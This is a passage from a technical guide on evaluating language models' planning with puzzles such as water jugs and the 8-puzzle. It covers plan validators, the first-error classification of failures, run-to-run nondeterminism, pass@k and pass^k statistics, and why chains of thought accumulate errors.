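A well-written explanation can't replace this check. The one in the (2, 5) example confidently stated that the goal had been reached. Asking another language model to judge the plan adds a second source of error. Suppose 30 of 100 plans are valid, and a judge accepts all of those plus a fifth of the 70 invalid ones. It accepts 44 plans, so the measured success rate is 44% instead of 30%, and nearly a third of the accepted plans don't work. A fifth is realistic, since the automatic judges in Igbinedion and colleagues' study missed about that share of the transcripts they should have flagged, although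 they were looking for complaints about length. There is no reason to accept such an error rate for puzzles like these, because a validator of a dozen lines makes no errors if its code is correct.

### Classifying a failure by its first error

Marking a plan invalid gives little information about why it failed. An evaluator can learn more by finding the first error, since many later errors will only be consequences of it.

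| First error | Meaning | Example with jugs of 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal action | the rules don't allow the action | "pour 1 litre out of the large jug" |
| Wrong arithmetic | the action is legal, but the model writes the wrong result | pouring large into small at (0, 5) gives "(3, 1)" |
| Lost state | the model continues from a different state than the one it last wrote | after writing (0, 2), it treats the small jug as full |
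| Loop | the plan keeps returning to earlier states and never gets to the goal | fill large, empty large, fill large, empty large |
| Stopping early | the model breaks off a plan that it describes as unfinished | "and so on" after three actions |
| Goal not reached | the model presents the plan as complete, but the last state is not a goal | the plan ends at (2, 5) |
| No answer given | the output has no plan that a program can read | the text ends before the final line |

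A list of actions alone can't distinguish all of these. Suppose a model tries to measure 3 litres with jugs of 5 and 14 by filling the large jug, pouring into the small one, emptying the small one and pouring again. The validator ends at (5, 4) and returns "goal not reached". But if the model also wrote its states as (0, 14), (5, 9), (0, 9) and (5, 3), we can see that it subtracted 5 from 9, got 3 and stopped because it seemed to have succeeded.

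To separate wrong arithmetic from a lost state, the evaluator should ask for the state before and after every action. If the "before" state differs from the previous "after" state, the model has lost track. If the "after" state doesn't follow from the "before" state and the action, the arithmetic is wrong. (Why models lose track of the state is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

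A plan that revisits a state can still be valid, so a loop should count as an error only if the plan fails.

When a plan ends in the wrong place, breadth-first search from its last state finds the fewest actions still needed to reach the goal. The plan that stops at (2, 5) needs one more action, and the plan that stops at (5, 4) needs eight.

Missing answers also have several causes, including refusals, unreadable formatting and reaching the token limit. Srivastava and colleagues flag any response that uses more than 85% of the limit, since the model may have run short of space.

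### Valid plans, short plans and correct reasoning

Luchins's jug problems show that a valid plan can be longer than necessary. A valid plan can also follow from a faulty chain of thought. A model might remember the famous six-action solution for jugs of 3 and 5, write a wrong state partway through its reasoning, and still give a plan that passes the check. Models also sometimes reason their way to a correct plan and then fail to report it.

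*Beyond Forgetting* has examples of this in its transcripts of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The researchers trained the model on ten kinds of puzzle, one after another, and jug puzzles were the seventh kind. They printed its attempts at one jug puzzle from four points in the training. The jugs hold 10, 11 and 11 litres, and the target is 3 litres.

| Point in training | Route in the chain of thought | Final answer |
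|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 10 actions, correct | none |
| After six other kinds of puzzle | 28 actions, correct | none |
| After jugs | 10 actions, correct | correct |
| After three more kinds | 10 actions, correct | correct |

All four chains reach 3 litres. In the second, the model numbers its 28 actions and gets every amount right, but its summary lists only 24. The summary omits one round of emptying, pouring, filling and pouring, so it ends with 4 litres in the 10-litre jug. An evaluator who took the summary as the answer would find a legal plan that misses the goal, and could easily conclude that the model can't do the arithmetic.

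The answers may be missing because the model ran out of tokens. The researchers limited responses to 1,024 tokens in training, and the first transcript breaks off mid-sentence just after listing the correct route. If the same limit applied there, the model was probably cut off while rechecking. Training on jugs would then have taught it to finish within the limit, which is useful but different from learning to plan.

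The scores fit either reading. On 64 new jug puzzles with 16 attempts each, the untrained model never succeeded, while a version trained with a related method, which mixed earlier puzzles back in, succeeded in 51.5% of attempts. The transcript shows the untrained model working out a jug puzzle, so its zero successes in 1,024 attempts don't mean it is completely unable to solve them. To measure how much of the improvement came from planning, the researchers would need to rerun the untrained model with a much higher limit.

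### Water jugs in the nine-puzzle study

The nine-puzzle study tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All six solved the water jugs puzzle up to level 3, but only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4 and none passed level 5. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits* describes this as a sharp "phase transition" at level 4.

The text of the study doesn't give the jug sizes and targets at each level, so readers can't calculate the shortest plans or tell whether level 5 needs 12 actions or 50. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, published their jug instances in a form like (5,14→1)/7, which means jugs of 5 and 14, a target of 1, and a minimum of seven states including the start. Anyone can rerun a search on these instances and find any mistakes.

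The study also doesn't state how many runs each model had at each level. It codes outcomes as pass, fail or collapse, which suggests a single run. If so, the results are very weak evidence about any one model. If a model passes its only run, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 2.5% to 100%. Gemini 3 Pro's lead at level 4 could easily be luck. If all six models had the same one-in-six chance of passing, exactly one would pass in about 40% of such tests. GPT-5 Pro failed level 4 although it had the best results across the nine puzzles, passing about 80% of the time.

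There is better evidence that the higher levels are harder, because it comes from all six models. They passed all 18 attempts on the first three levels and one of 12 on the last two. But if each level had only one instance, an odd feature of the level-4 instance could have caused part of the drop.

Single runs also can't show that the drop was sudden, which matters to the study's argument. It proposes that a model that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should fail abruptly. It also gives a formula for the chance of success,

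P ≈ pᴸ

where p is the chance of getting one step right and L is the length of the shortest plan. With p = 0.95, this chance falls smoothly from 81% for 4 actions to 66% for 8 and 44% for 16. A single run at each length can only pass or fail, so even this smooth decline would look like a sudden collapse.

The word "collapse" can also confuse readers, because the study uses it in two senses. As an outcome, it means that the model produced no complete, readable solution within its token budget, which the researchers did not raise for harder levels. This can include answers that were too long or badly formatted, so a reader who sees that a model "collapsed" on level 5 can't tell whether it made a mistake with the water or ran out of tokens. Elsewhere, "reasoning collapse" means a steep fall in the success rate.

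Other researchers have used more runs. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, ran 40 independent trials at each depth, on tasks that took from 5 to 50 steps. Five runs per level can already reveal problems that one would hide. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved 5 out of 5 "trivial" instances of Solo, a Sudoku-type puzzle, then 0 out of 5 "easy" ones, 5 out of 5 "normal" ones and 4 out of 5 "hard" ones. Difficulty can't explain the zero, and neither can bad luck, if the model's true success rate was anywhere near its rate on the other levels. On the easy instances it wrote about 800 tokens on average, fewer than on the trivial ones, so something about that level probably made it answer too soon or in the wrong form. The way to find out is to read the five outputs and classify their first errors. (The next section covers how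 many runs an evaluator needs.)

### Failures on the 8-puzzle

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, recorded why each attempt ended. They gave four models the same 50 random 8-puzzles, ten from each of five ranges of shortest solution length. The models had no tools, could write up to 64,000 tokens, and had 30 minutes per response.

The study compared three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second added three worked examples that showed the board after every move. The third used the same three boards but showed them being solved by a written search, guided by how many rows and columns each tile was from its place.

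| Model | Rules only | Worked examples | Written search | Best result with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | about 8% | 22% | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | below 8% | below 8% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers sorted failures into invalid moves, loops, stopping before the goal, unreadable answers, running out of time or tokens, and refusals or requests for clarification. Invalid moves were the main problem for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for Llama with most prompts. GPT-5-mini refused or asked for clarification much more often when the prompt contained examples.

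After a failure, the model had up to three more attempts, starting from the last valid board. The researchers tried three kinds of feedback:

- *Repeat* presented the board as a new puzzle, with no comment.
- *Specific* also told the model what had gone wrong, such as which tile it could not move.
- *Suggestive* added the length of the shortest solution from that board.

GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% with the written-search prompt and suggestive feedback, but with the worked-examples prompt it did worse as the feedback became more detailed. GPT-5-mini scored highest with simple repetition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well with repetition as with anything else. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from extra attempts and from a program that kept the valid part of each plan.

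In its best condition, GPT-5-Thinking's valid solutions averaged 49 moves, while the shortest solutions to the same puzzles averaged 21. The model used about 75,000 tokens and 24 minutes per solved puzzle.

In the study's example of feedback, a model gave an 18-move plan whose eighth move was illegal because tile 1 was not next to the gap. After being told about the error and the shortest solution length, the model produced a correct 12-move continuation, which moved tile 6 and then repeated the 11 moves left in the original plan. The original plan was therefore correct except for one missing move. The validator was right to reject it, but omitting one move from a good plan is a very different problem from having no plan.

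In a final experiment, a program supplied the list of legal moves. At each step the model saw the current board, the legal moves and its previous move, then picked one move. Each model was allowed 50 moves per puzzle, and no 8-puzzle needs more than 31, but none of the models solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually used all 50 moves. It averaged nearly 47 valid moves but brought the tiles only about six squares closer to their places in total.

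This result is weaker evidence of poor planning than Schepanowski and Ling suggest. They reason that illegal moves were no longer possible, but the model also had no record of the boards it had visited, which breadth-first search depends on, and returning to any of them ended the attempt. It also had to choose a direction again at every step instead of following one plan to the end. GPT-5-Thinking had solved up to 30% of the same puzzles when it wrote out the whole plan, so it could plan at least some of them. The result fits Su and colleagues' finding that models did worse on the Tower of Hanoi when they moved one disk at a time. A better test of planning would supply the list of visited boards along with the legal moves.

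### Whether models can check their own plans

If a model could reliably find its own mistakes, it could correct a plan before submitting it. Evidence from 2025 mostly suggests that models can't yet do this. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models trained to review their own work still failed on larger puzzles. In the river-crossing transcript discussed earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected legal moves and overlooked a real violation.

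Schepanowski and Ling report that models often presented faulty solutions to the 8-puzzle as if they were correct, which they call false confidence. The prompt may be partly responsible, because the rules-only version required the model to output only its list of moves, leaving no room to express doubt. A model could still decline to answer, as GPT-5-mini sometimes did, but the researchers did not ask any model whether its plan was valid.

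Checking can also leave a model without an answer, as it probably did for the untrained model in *Beyond Forgetting*. By the end of training, the model no longer did a separate check and still gave a correct plan, though a check might have caught an error on a harder puzzle.

The evidence for newer models is better but indirect. In Li and colleagues' rail puzzles, GPT-6.1 Terra was much better at predicting where finished layouts would take the cars than at designing layouts. A validator mostly follows a given plan, so this model may be better at checking plans than at making them. But the model had not designed these layouts, and a model that has just made a mistake may repeat it when reviewing its own work.

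An evaluator can test self-checking with the jug puzzles. Half of the test plans should be valid, and the other half should each contain one altered action that makes the plan fail. The validator should confirm which plans are valid. The evaluator then shows the model each plan in a new conversation and asks whether it works and, if not, which step is the first to go wrong. The results should include how often the model accepts a broken plan and how often it rejects a valid one. Repeating the test with the model's own earlier plans, some valid and some not, would show whether it is more likely to accept plans it wrote. The evaluator should leave out the original chain of thought so that the model has to work out the states again instead of copying them.

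## Repeating the run to measure consistency

A validator checks whether one plan works, but a second run on the same instance may produce a different plan. In *Using Language Models For Knowledge Acquisition in Natural Language Reasoning Problems* (March 2023), Lin, Shou and Chen saw ChatGPT's responses vary when they gave it the same logic puzzle more than once. After trying a couple of puzzles, they stopped repeating them and recorded only the first response to each. A single response doesn't show how often a model succeeds, so an evaluator has to run the same instance many times.

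### Why the same prompt gives different plans

The most familiar cause of differences between runs is the random sampling of tokens. The *temperature* setting controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0, decoding is greedy, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

Repeating a run often doesn't give the same result, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 4 and 4 to 1,230. If it adds them one at a time, it gets 1,234 each time and rounds back to 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. A language model calculates its token probabilities from many sums like these, so the order of addition slightly affects the probabilities.

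*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order changes between runs. A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch whose size depends on how busy the server is. To keep the processor's cores occupied, the software divides the sums differently for small batches than for large ones. The same request therefore gets slightly different numbers at different times of day. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the output then builds on different text.

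To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The change made the server slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fastest deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

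Small rounding differences have more chances to change the answer when the chain of thought is long. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. For the two models without reasoning training, it was below 2 points. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed all the variation on this test but required more computing.

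Yuan, Li and colleagues said the order of addition changes partly because of how the processor schedules parallel work. Thinking Machines rejected that explanation because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives exactly the same result. Both groups agree that batch size matters, but users of commercial models can't control it.

The provider may also update a model, or the software around it, without changing the model's name or telling users, so runs a month apart may test different systems. An evaluator can guard against this by using a dated model version, where the provider offers one, and by repeating some of the earliest instances at the end of the test.

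Two runs can have similar total scores but differ considerably on individual tasks. In *ReFold* (2026), one AI agent attempted the same 50 tasks twice at temperature 0 and solved 37 the first time and 39 the second. In the second run, it failed three tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed, so eight outcomes changed.

Breadth-first search has no such variation. Once the programmer fixes the order in which it tries actions, the search visits the same states and returns the same plan on every run. A different order may produce a different plan of the same length. Missionaries and cannibals, for example, has four plans with 11 crossings, and the order determines which one the search finds.

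### Different plans and different outcomes

Some variation between a model's runs is harmless. For jugs of 3 and 5 litres, a model that alternates between the six-action plan and the eight-action plan succeeds every time, because both measure 4 litres. If it alternates between the six-action plan and the faulty one that stops at (2, 5), it succeeds half the time, and if it always gives the faulty plan, it fails every time even though its runs are perfectly consistent.

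The evaluator should therefore check every plan with the validator and compare the outcomes rather than the wording. Recording plan lengths is also useful, because a model may always find a valid plan but only sometimes a shortest one.

### Three measures of success

With k runs on each instance, an evaluator can calculate:

- *average success*, the share of all runs that succeed, which researchers often write as pass@1
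- *success in at least one of k runs*, or pass@k
- *success in all k runs*, or pass^k, which is the measure of consistency

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, treats pass@k as a sign of capability and pass^k as a sign of reliability. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) introduced an intermediate measure, G-Pass@k, which lets the evaluator set the share of the k runs that must succeed.

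If a model solves an instance with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(all succeed) = pᵏ

If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and the chance that all eight fail is one in 100 million.

| Success per run | At least one of 8 runs | All 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
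| 20% | 83% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 17% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% |

These formulas apply to a single instance. Using the average success rate for a whole test can give badly wrong results, because success rates differ between instances. If a model always solves nine instances out of ten and never solves the tenth, its average, pass@8 and pass^8 are all 90%. A model that solves every instance 90% of the time has the same average, but its pass^8 is 43%.

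*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each model eight times on auditing tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% of its runs. It solved 87% of the tasks at least once and 44% all eight times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 5% all eight times. Two weaker models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both averaged 29%, but GLM-5.2 solved 16% of the tasks in all eight runs and Kimi K3 almost none. Someone who needs dependable results would therefore prefer GLM-5.2, though someone who can check answers and try again might prefer Kimi K3.

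If the evaluator has more than k runs of an instance, the best estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeds. With c successes in n runs, this share is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 8, it is about 35%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the eighth power gives 43%. This method overestimates on average, because chance errors in the observed rate raise its eighth power more than they lower it.

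### How many successes show that a model is reliable

Suppose a model's true success rate on an instance is 99%. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is 0.99ⁿ, and with a lower success rate the chance is smaller still. To say with 95% confidence that the rate exceeds 99%, the evaluator needs enough unbroken successes to bring this chance below 5%:

0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

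That takes 299 runs without a failure. The same calculation gives the number for other rates.

| Success rate to establish | Successes needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| over 90% | 29 |
| over 95% | 59 |
| over 99% | 299 |
| over 99.9% | 2,995 |

If one run fails, the evaluator needs 473 runs in total, including that failure, to support the same claim about a 99% success rate. Ten successes in ten runs show only that the true success rate is above 74%.

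*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula for consecutive failures. After 299 failures in a row, an evaluator can say that the success rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

This assumes that the runs are independent and that the tested instances are representative of those the evaluator wants to make a claim about. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that more observations don't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks or a biased judge. For example, 299 successes on jugs of 3 and 5 litres don't show how reliably the model solves puzzles with jugs of 5 and 14 litres. A search program doesn't need this kind of evidence, because the proof that it always finds a shortest plan covers every instance that fits in memory.

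### ReasonBENCH

*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) is the most systematic study of this variation. It compared 12 models with a plain prompt and, separately, ten reasoning strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The strategies included ordinary chain of thought, majority voting and several that search through partial solutions. The six tasks ranged from science problems to writing sonnets. The standard was 30 runs per configuration, although some appendix results use only 10 or 20.

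The task most like a planning puzzle is the Game of 24. The player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8). A state is the set of numbers still available, and an action replaces two of them with the result of combining them. There are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of actions, so a program can try them all instantly.

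Average scores on 100 of these puzzles ranged from 0 to 95.9% across models, and from 0.4% to 21.3% across strategies with GPT-4.1 Nano. Choosing a better model therefore raised scores much more than choosing a better strategy for a weak model.

Scores varied enough between runs to change rankings. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the leading strategy outscored its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs, and the leading model outscored its nearest rival in 88%. Comparing the two strategies with one run each would therefore have failed to identify the better one about 23% of the time.

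Potatmitis and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores on individual questions came from each source. About three quarters came from factors they could identify, mainly question difficulty and how well each system suited each task, and the rest was unexplained. Differences between whole runs accounted for only 1.2% of the variation in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models.

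Repetition can change a ranking even though it accounts for only about 1% of the variation. That 1% measures only whether all the questions in a run tended to go well or badly together, which they rarely did. When some questions go from right to wrong between runs and others go from wrong to right, the variation falls mostly in the unexplained quarter. The analysis had already accounted for each question's difficulty and each system's strengths, so changes on individual questions between runs probably make up most of that quarter.

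These changes mostly cancel out in a total score, but the remaining variation may be larger than the difference between two similar strategies. Suppose one strategy has a 55% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and another has a 50% chance. Each total has a standard deviation of about 5 points, as large as the true gap, so the better strategy scores higher in only about three of every four paired runs. If the evaluator averages ten runs of each, the better strategy has the higher average about 99% of the time.

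The variation persisted at temperature 0. Potatmitis and colleagues ran three strategies on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Two of the nine combinations of strategy and task were uninformative because they always gave the same score. In the other seven, scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more, so sampling can't be the only cause. Changes in batch size probably contribute, but the researchers did not test them directly. Some of the strategies also make random choices that the temperature setting doesn't affect.

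### Which remedies work

*Majority voting*, also called self-consistency, takes several samples and returns the most common answer. Like the votes on single moves described earlier, it helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If an instance has only one right and one wrong answer, and each sample has a 60% chance of being right, a vote of 25 independent samples is right about 85% of the time. If each sample has only a 40% chance, the vote is right about 15% of the time.

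Repeated samples come from the same model and often share its mistakes. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this correlation makes them less diverse than their number suggests. Even with many samples, a close vote can be unstable. In *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026), all 16 samples agreed on 457 of 1,000 questions. Another 16 samples changed the winning answer on 33 of the 201 questions with the closest votes.

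In ReasonBENCH, majority voting had the most run-to-run noise of the ten strategies, about three times as much as ordinary chain of thought. It also had a lower average score, 22.7% against 27.9%. The prompts and answer formats probably caused the lower average, because after the researchers improved both, voting scored 41.0% and chain of thought 39.8%. Those improvements raised every strategy's average but did not noticeably reduce the run-to-run noise.

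Choosing the most common plan across runs works badly because different valid plans can split the vote. Suppose that, in ten runs of the puzzle with 3- and 5-litre jugs, three return the six-action plan, three return the eight-action plan, and four return the faulty plan that stops at (2, 5). The faulty plan wins, although six of the ten plans are valid.

A validator solves this problem. The evaluator can sample up to k plans and keep any that passes, so the chance of success is pass@k. If each run succeeds 30% of the time, eight runs produce at least one valid plan 94% of the time. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) applies a similar idea to problems that, unlike jug puzzles, have no exact validator. It has a model check the reasoning behind each distinct answer, so that a correct minority answer can win.

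Repeated sampling with a validator can't help if the model's chance of success is close to zero. It also tests the model and validator together rather than the model alone, so its results belong in a separate column from those of single runs and should include the compute used to generate the discarded plans.

Strategies that search through partial solutions also benefit from accurate checks along the way. For the Game of 24, Potatmitis and colleagues replaced the estimates that guided three such strategies with exact judgments of whether each partial solution could still reach 24. Average scores rose and the variation between runs fell. This is evidence that errors in the estimates contributed to the instability, but for puzzles this small, a program that can check every partial solution exactly can also solve the puzzle.

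In three pairs of OpenAI models, the larger "mini" version scored higher than the "nano" version, and its scores varied less between runs. Raising the reasoning effort setting on GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with ten runs at each level, led the models to write more tokens but did not reliably make their scores higher or more consistent.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) found much the same with newer models and a very different task. Two agents, which could query the data or write code to analyse it, looked for the causes of 90 faults in systems made of many small web services. Each agent went through all the cases three times with GPT-6 Luna and three times with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol.

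With the stronger model, the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share solved in some passes but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from cases that the weaker model already solved in some passes. The coding agent's score ranged from 62% to 76% over its three passes with Luna, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% with Sol. Higher reasoning effort added 2 to 4 points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long.

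This gain in stability comes partly from the higher scores, since a model that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. It still matters for planning tests, because a single run with a weak model may miss many puzzles that the model can solve. Comparing single runs may therefore exaggerate how much more a stronger model can solve.

### A protocol for repeated runs

Ten runs per instance are a reasonable start for the 40-instance jug test described earlier, giving 400 answers for each model and setting, each in a new conversation. In ReasonBENCH, the typical 95% confidence interval for a score was about 5 points wide after three runs, 2 to 3 points after ten, and just under 2 points after 30.

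Those intervals cover only the variation from rerunning the same 40 puzzles. They don't include the uncertainty from having chosen these puzzles and not others, which can be much larger. New puzzles are usually more useful than extra runs on old ones for estimating average success on a type of puzzle, but measuring consistency requires extra runs.

To claim a success rate above 99% for a type of puzzle rather than a single instance, the evaluator can generate 299 new instances at random and run each once, and all 299 runs must succeed.

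Two models should attempt the same instances. *DecoyCount* (2026) counts a difference in total score between two single runs as reliable only when it exceeds about 1.96 × σ × √2, where σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs. If σ is 4 points, the threshold is about 11 points. Averaging ten runs of each model lowers it to about 3.5. To compare consistency, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts the tasks that switch between being solved in every run and failing at least once. An evaluator can count jug puzzles the same way to see whether one model is steadier across the whole test or only on a few instances.

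The report of the test should include:

- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and effort settings, and the token limit
- the number of successes and runs for each instance, such as 7 out of 10, so that readers can calculate all three measures themselves
- average success, pass@k and pass^k, with the value of k and confidence intervals
- how many runs ended without an answer, and why

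The number of runs matters most when none of them fail. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found published safety results with failure rates of zero or nearly zero but no stated number of attempts, so readers cannot put an upper limit on the true rate.

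## Why a chain of thought goes wrong where search does not

Breadth-first search computes every state exactly and records each one it visits, while a chain of thought guarantees neither. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for its errors: small slips add up over many steps, the model loses track of the state, it explores options unsystematically, or it repeats familiar patterns instead of following a procedure. More than one can apply to the same model, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

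### Small errors over many steps

The nine-puzzle study gives the chance of success over L steps as pᴸ. This formula assumes that each step has the same chance p of being right, regardless of earlier steps, and that a single wrong step makes the plan fail.

| Plan | Steps | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jugs of 3 and 5, target 4 | 6 | 94% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Jugs of 5 and 14, target 2 | 14 | 87% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
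| Tower of Hanoi, 7 disks | 127 | 28% | 88% | 98.7% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

A search program's chance of making an error also grows with the number of steps, but its error rate per step is so low that errors matter only in very long runs, such as the month-long search of the 15-puzzle.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to some level s:

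L = ln s / ln p

If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. Improving accuracy per step by less than one percentage point therefore lets the model handle tasks ten times as long.

One experiment tested models on a task that needs no planning. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Without written reasoning, however, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

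The error rate also rose as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the model's earlier answers in the conversation. When all of these were correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, so one error made the next more likely. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But they began a new chain of thought each turn and did not refer back to their old answers. In a single long chain, an earlier error remains in the context, so it may still lead to more errors.

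Errors also cluster on particular steps. Two models could each complete a 127-move plan 28% of the time for different reasons. One might have a 1% chance of error on every move, while the other makes no errors except on one move, which it gets wrong 72% of the time. Taking a majority vote over repeated samples of each move would remove nearly all of the first model's errors but would make the second model fail almost always.

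In Checker Jumping, o4-mini was more like the second model. Pushkin and Abbé used one call per move with voting, and found that its success rate fell from 76% with 11 checkers of each colour to 16% with 12 and zero with 13. The difficult moves mostly varied between models, so the puzzle alone can't explain why they were difficult. Voting worked for Meyerson and colleagues because the Tower of Hanoi had no moves that were difficult in this way for their models.

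A model may also be able to correct its errors. If it finds and corrects a share r of them, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 99% and r = 90%, the chance of completing 127 steps rises from 28% to 88%. Pushkin and Abbé's results suggest that models can sometimes correct themselves. When asked for eight moves instead of one, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got more of the hardest moves right, perhaps because the later moves exposed a contradiction.

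Mistakes are especially easy to recover from in jug puzzles. After a bad move, the solver can empty both jugs and start again. A later move can also erase an error in the recorded amounts. If the model writes (3, 1) instead of (3, 2) and then empties the large jug, the result is (3, 0) either way.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to applying the formula to every token. They argue that most tokens are easy to predict from their surroundings, and only a few "key" tokens depend on distant context. With k key tokens among n, they estimate the chance of a correct text as

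P ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the rest. If 1,000 tokens include 10 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the others are always right, the text is correct 90% of the time. A 1% error rate on all 1,000 would give 0.004%.

Arbuzov and colleagues give a plausible account of how models write coherent pages of prose, though it rests on other people's findings and includes no new experiment. The account is less reassuring for planning. They expect the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text, but each action in a plan must be right, so a plan twice as long has at least twice as many key tokens.

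A constant error rate also can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on Apple's puzzles, was almost perfect at a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move river crossing. If a model with a constant error rate completed 5% of 11-move plans, it would get about 76% of steps right and complete a 31-move plan about once in 4,600 attempts. Accumulated error does make long plans harder, but failures on short ones need another explanation.

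### Losing track of the state

A search program stores the state (3, 2) in a variable, which stays the same until the program changes it. A language model has no such variable, so it has to retrieve the state from earlier text. Nearly all current models are *transformers*, which do this through a mechanism called *attention*. For each new token, attention gives every earlier token a weight and combines their information in proportion to the weights. To continue from (3, 2), the model has to pick out the latest state from a text that may contain dozens of old ones.

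Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that this retrieval becomes less reliable as the chain grows. In their main test, PermutationProbe, the model gets a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and must rearrange it into a target order by swapping neighbouring items. Each puzzle's shortest plan has between 1 and 60 swaps. The model is prompted to write the new order after every swap, and a program checks whether the swaps produce the target.

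This puzzle needs almost no planning. A solver that keeps swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target will always produce a shortest plan. Failures therefore probably come more from losing track of the row than from difficulty finding a plan.

There are seven other kinds of task, including simulating logic circuits, following variables through Python code, and solving problems from existing benchmarks for software repair, web navigation and database queries. The twelve models are GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, four reasoning models (o3, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) and four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. On PermutationProbe, each model attempted 5,000 puzzles three times.

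Guo and colleagues define a model's *deterministic horizon* as the length of the shortest plan at which its accuracy without tools crosses 50%. This horizon ranged from 19 to 31 steps across the models.

| Model | Horizon | Accuracy on puzzles of more than 20 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 24.6% |
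| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 39.7% |

The two measures don't always rank models in the same order. Llama 3.3 70B has a longer horizon than GPT-4o but a lower score on the longer puzzles, so the horizons are best treated as rough estimates. The longest horizon is o3-mini's, at 31.

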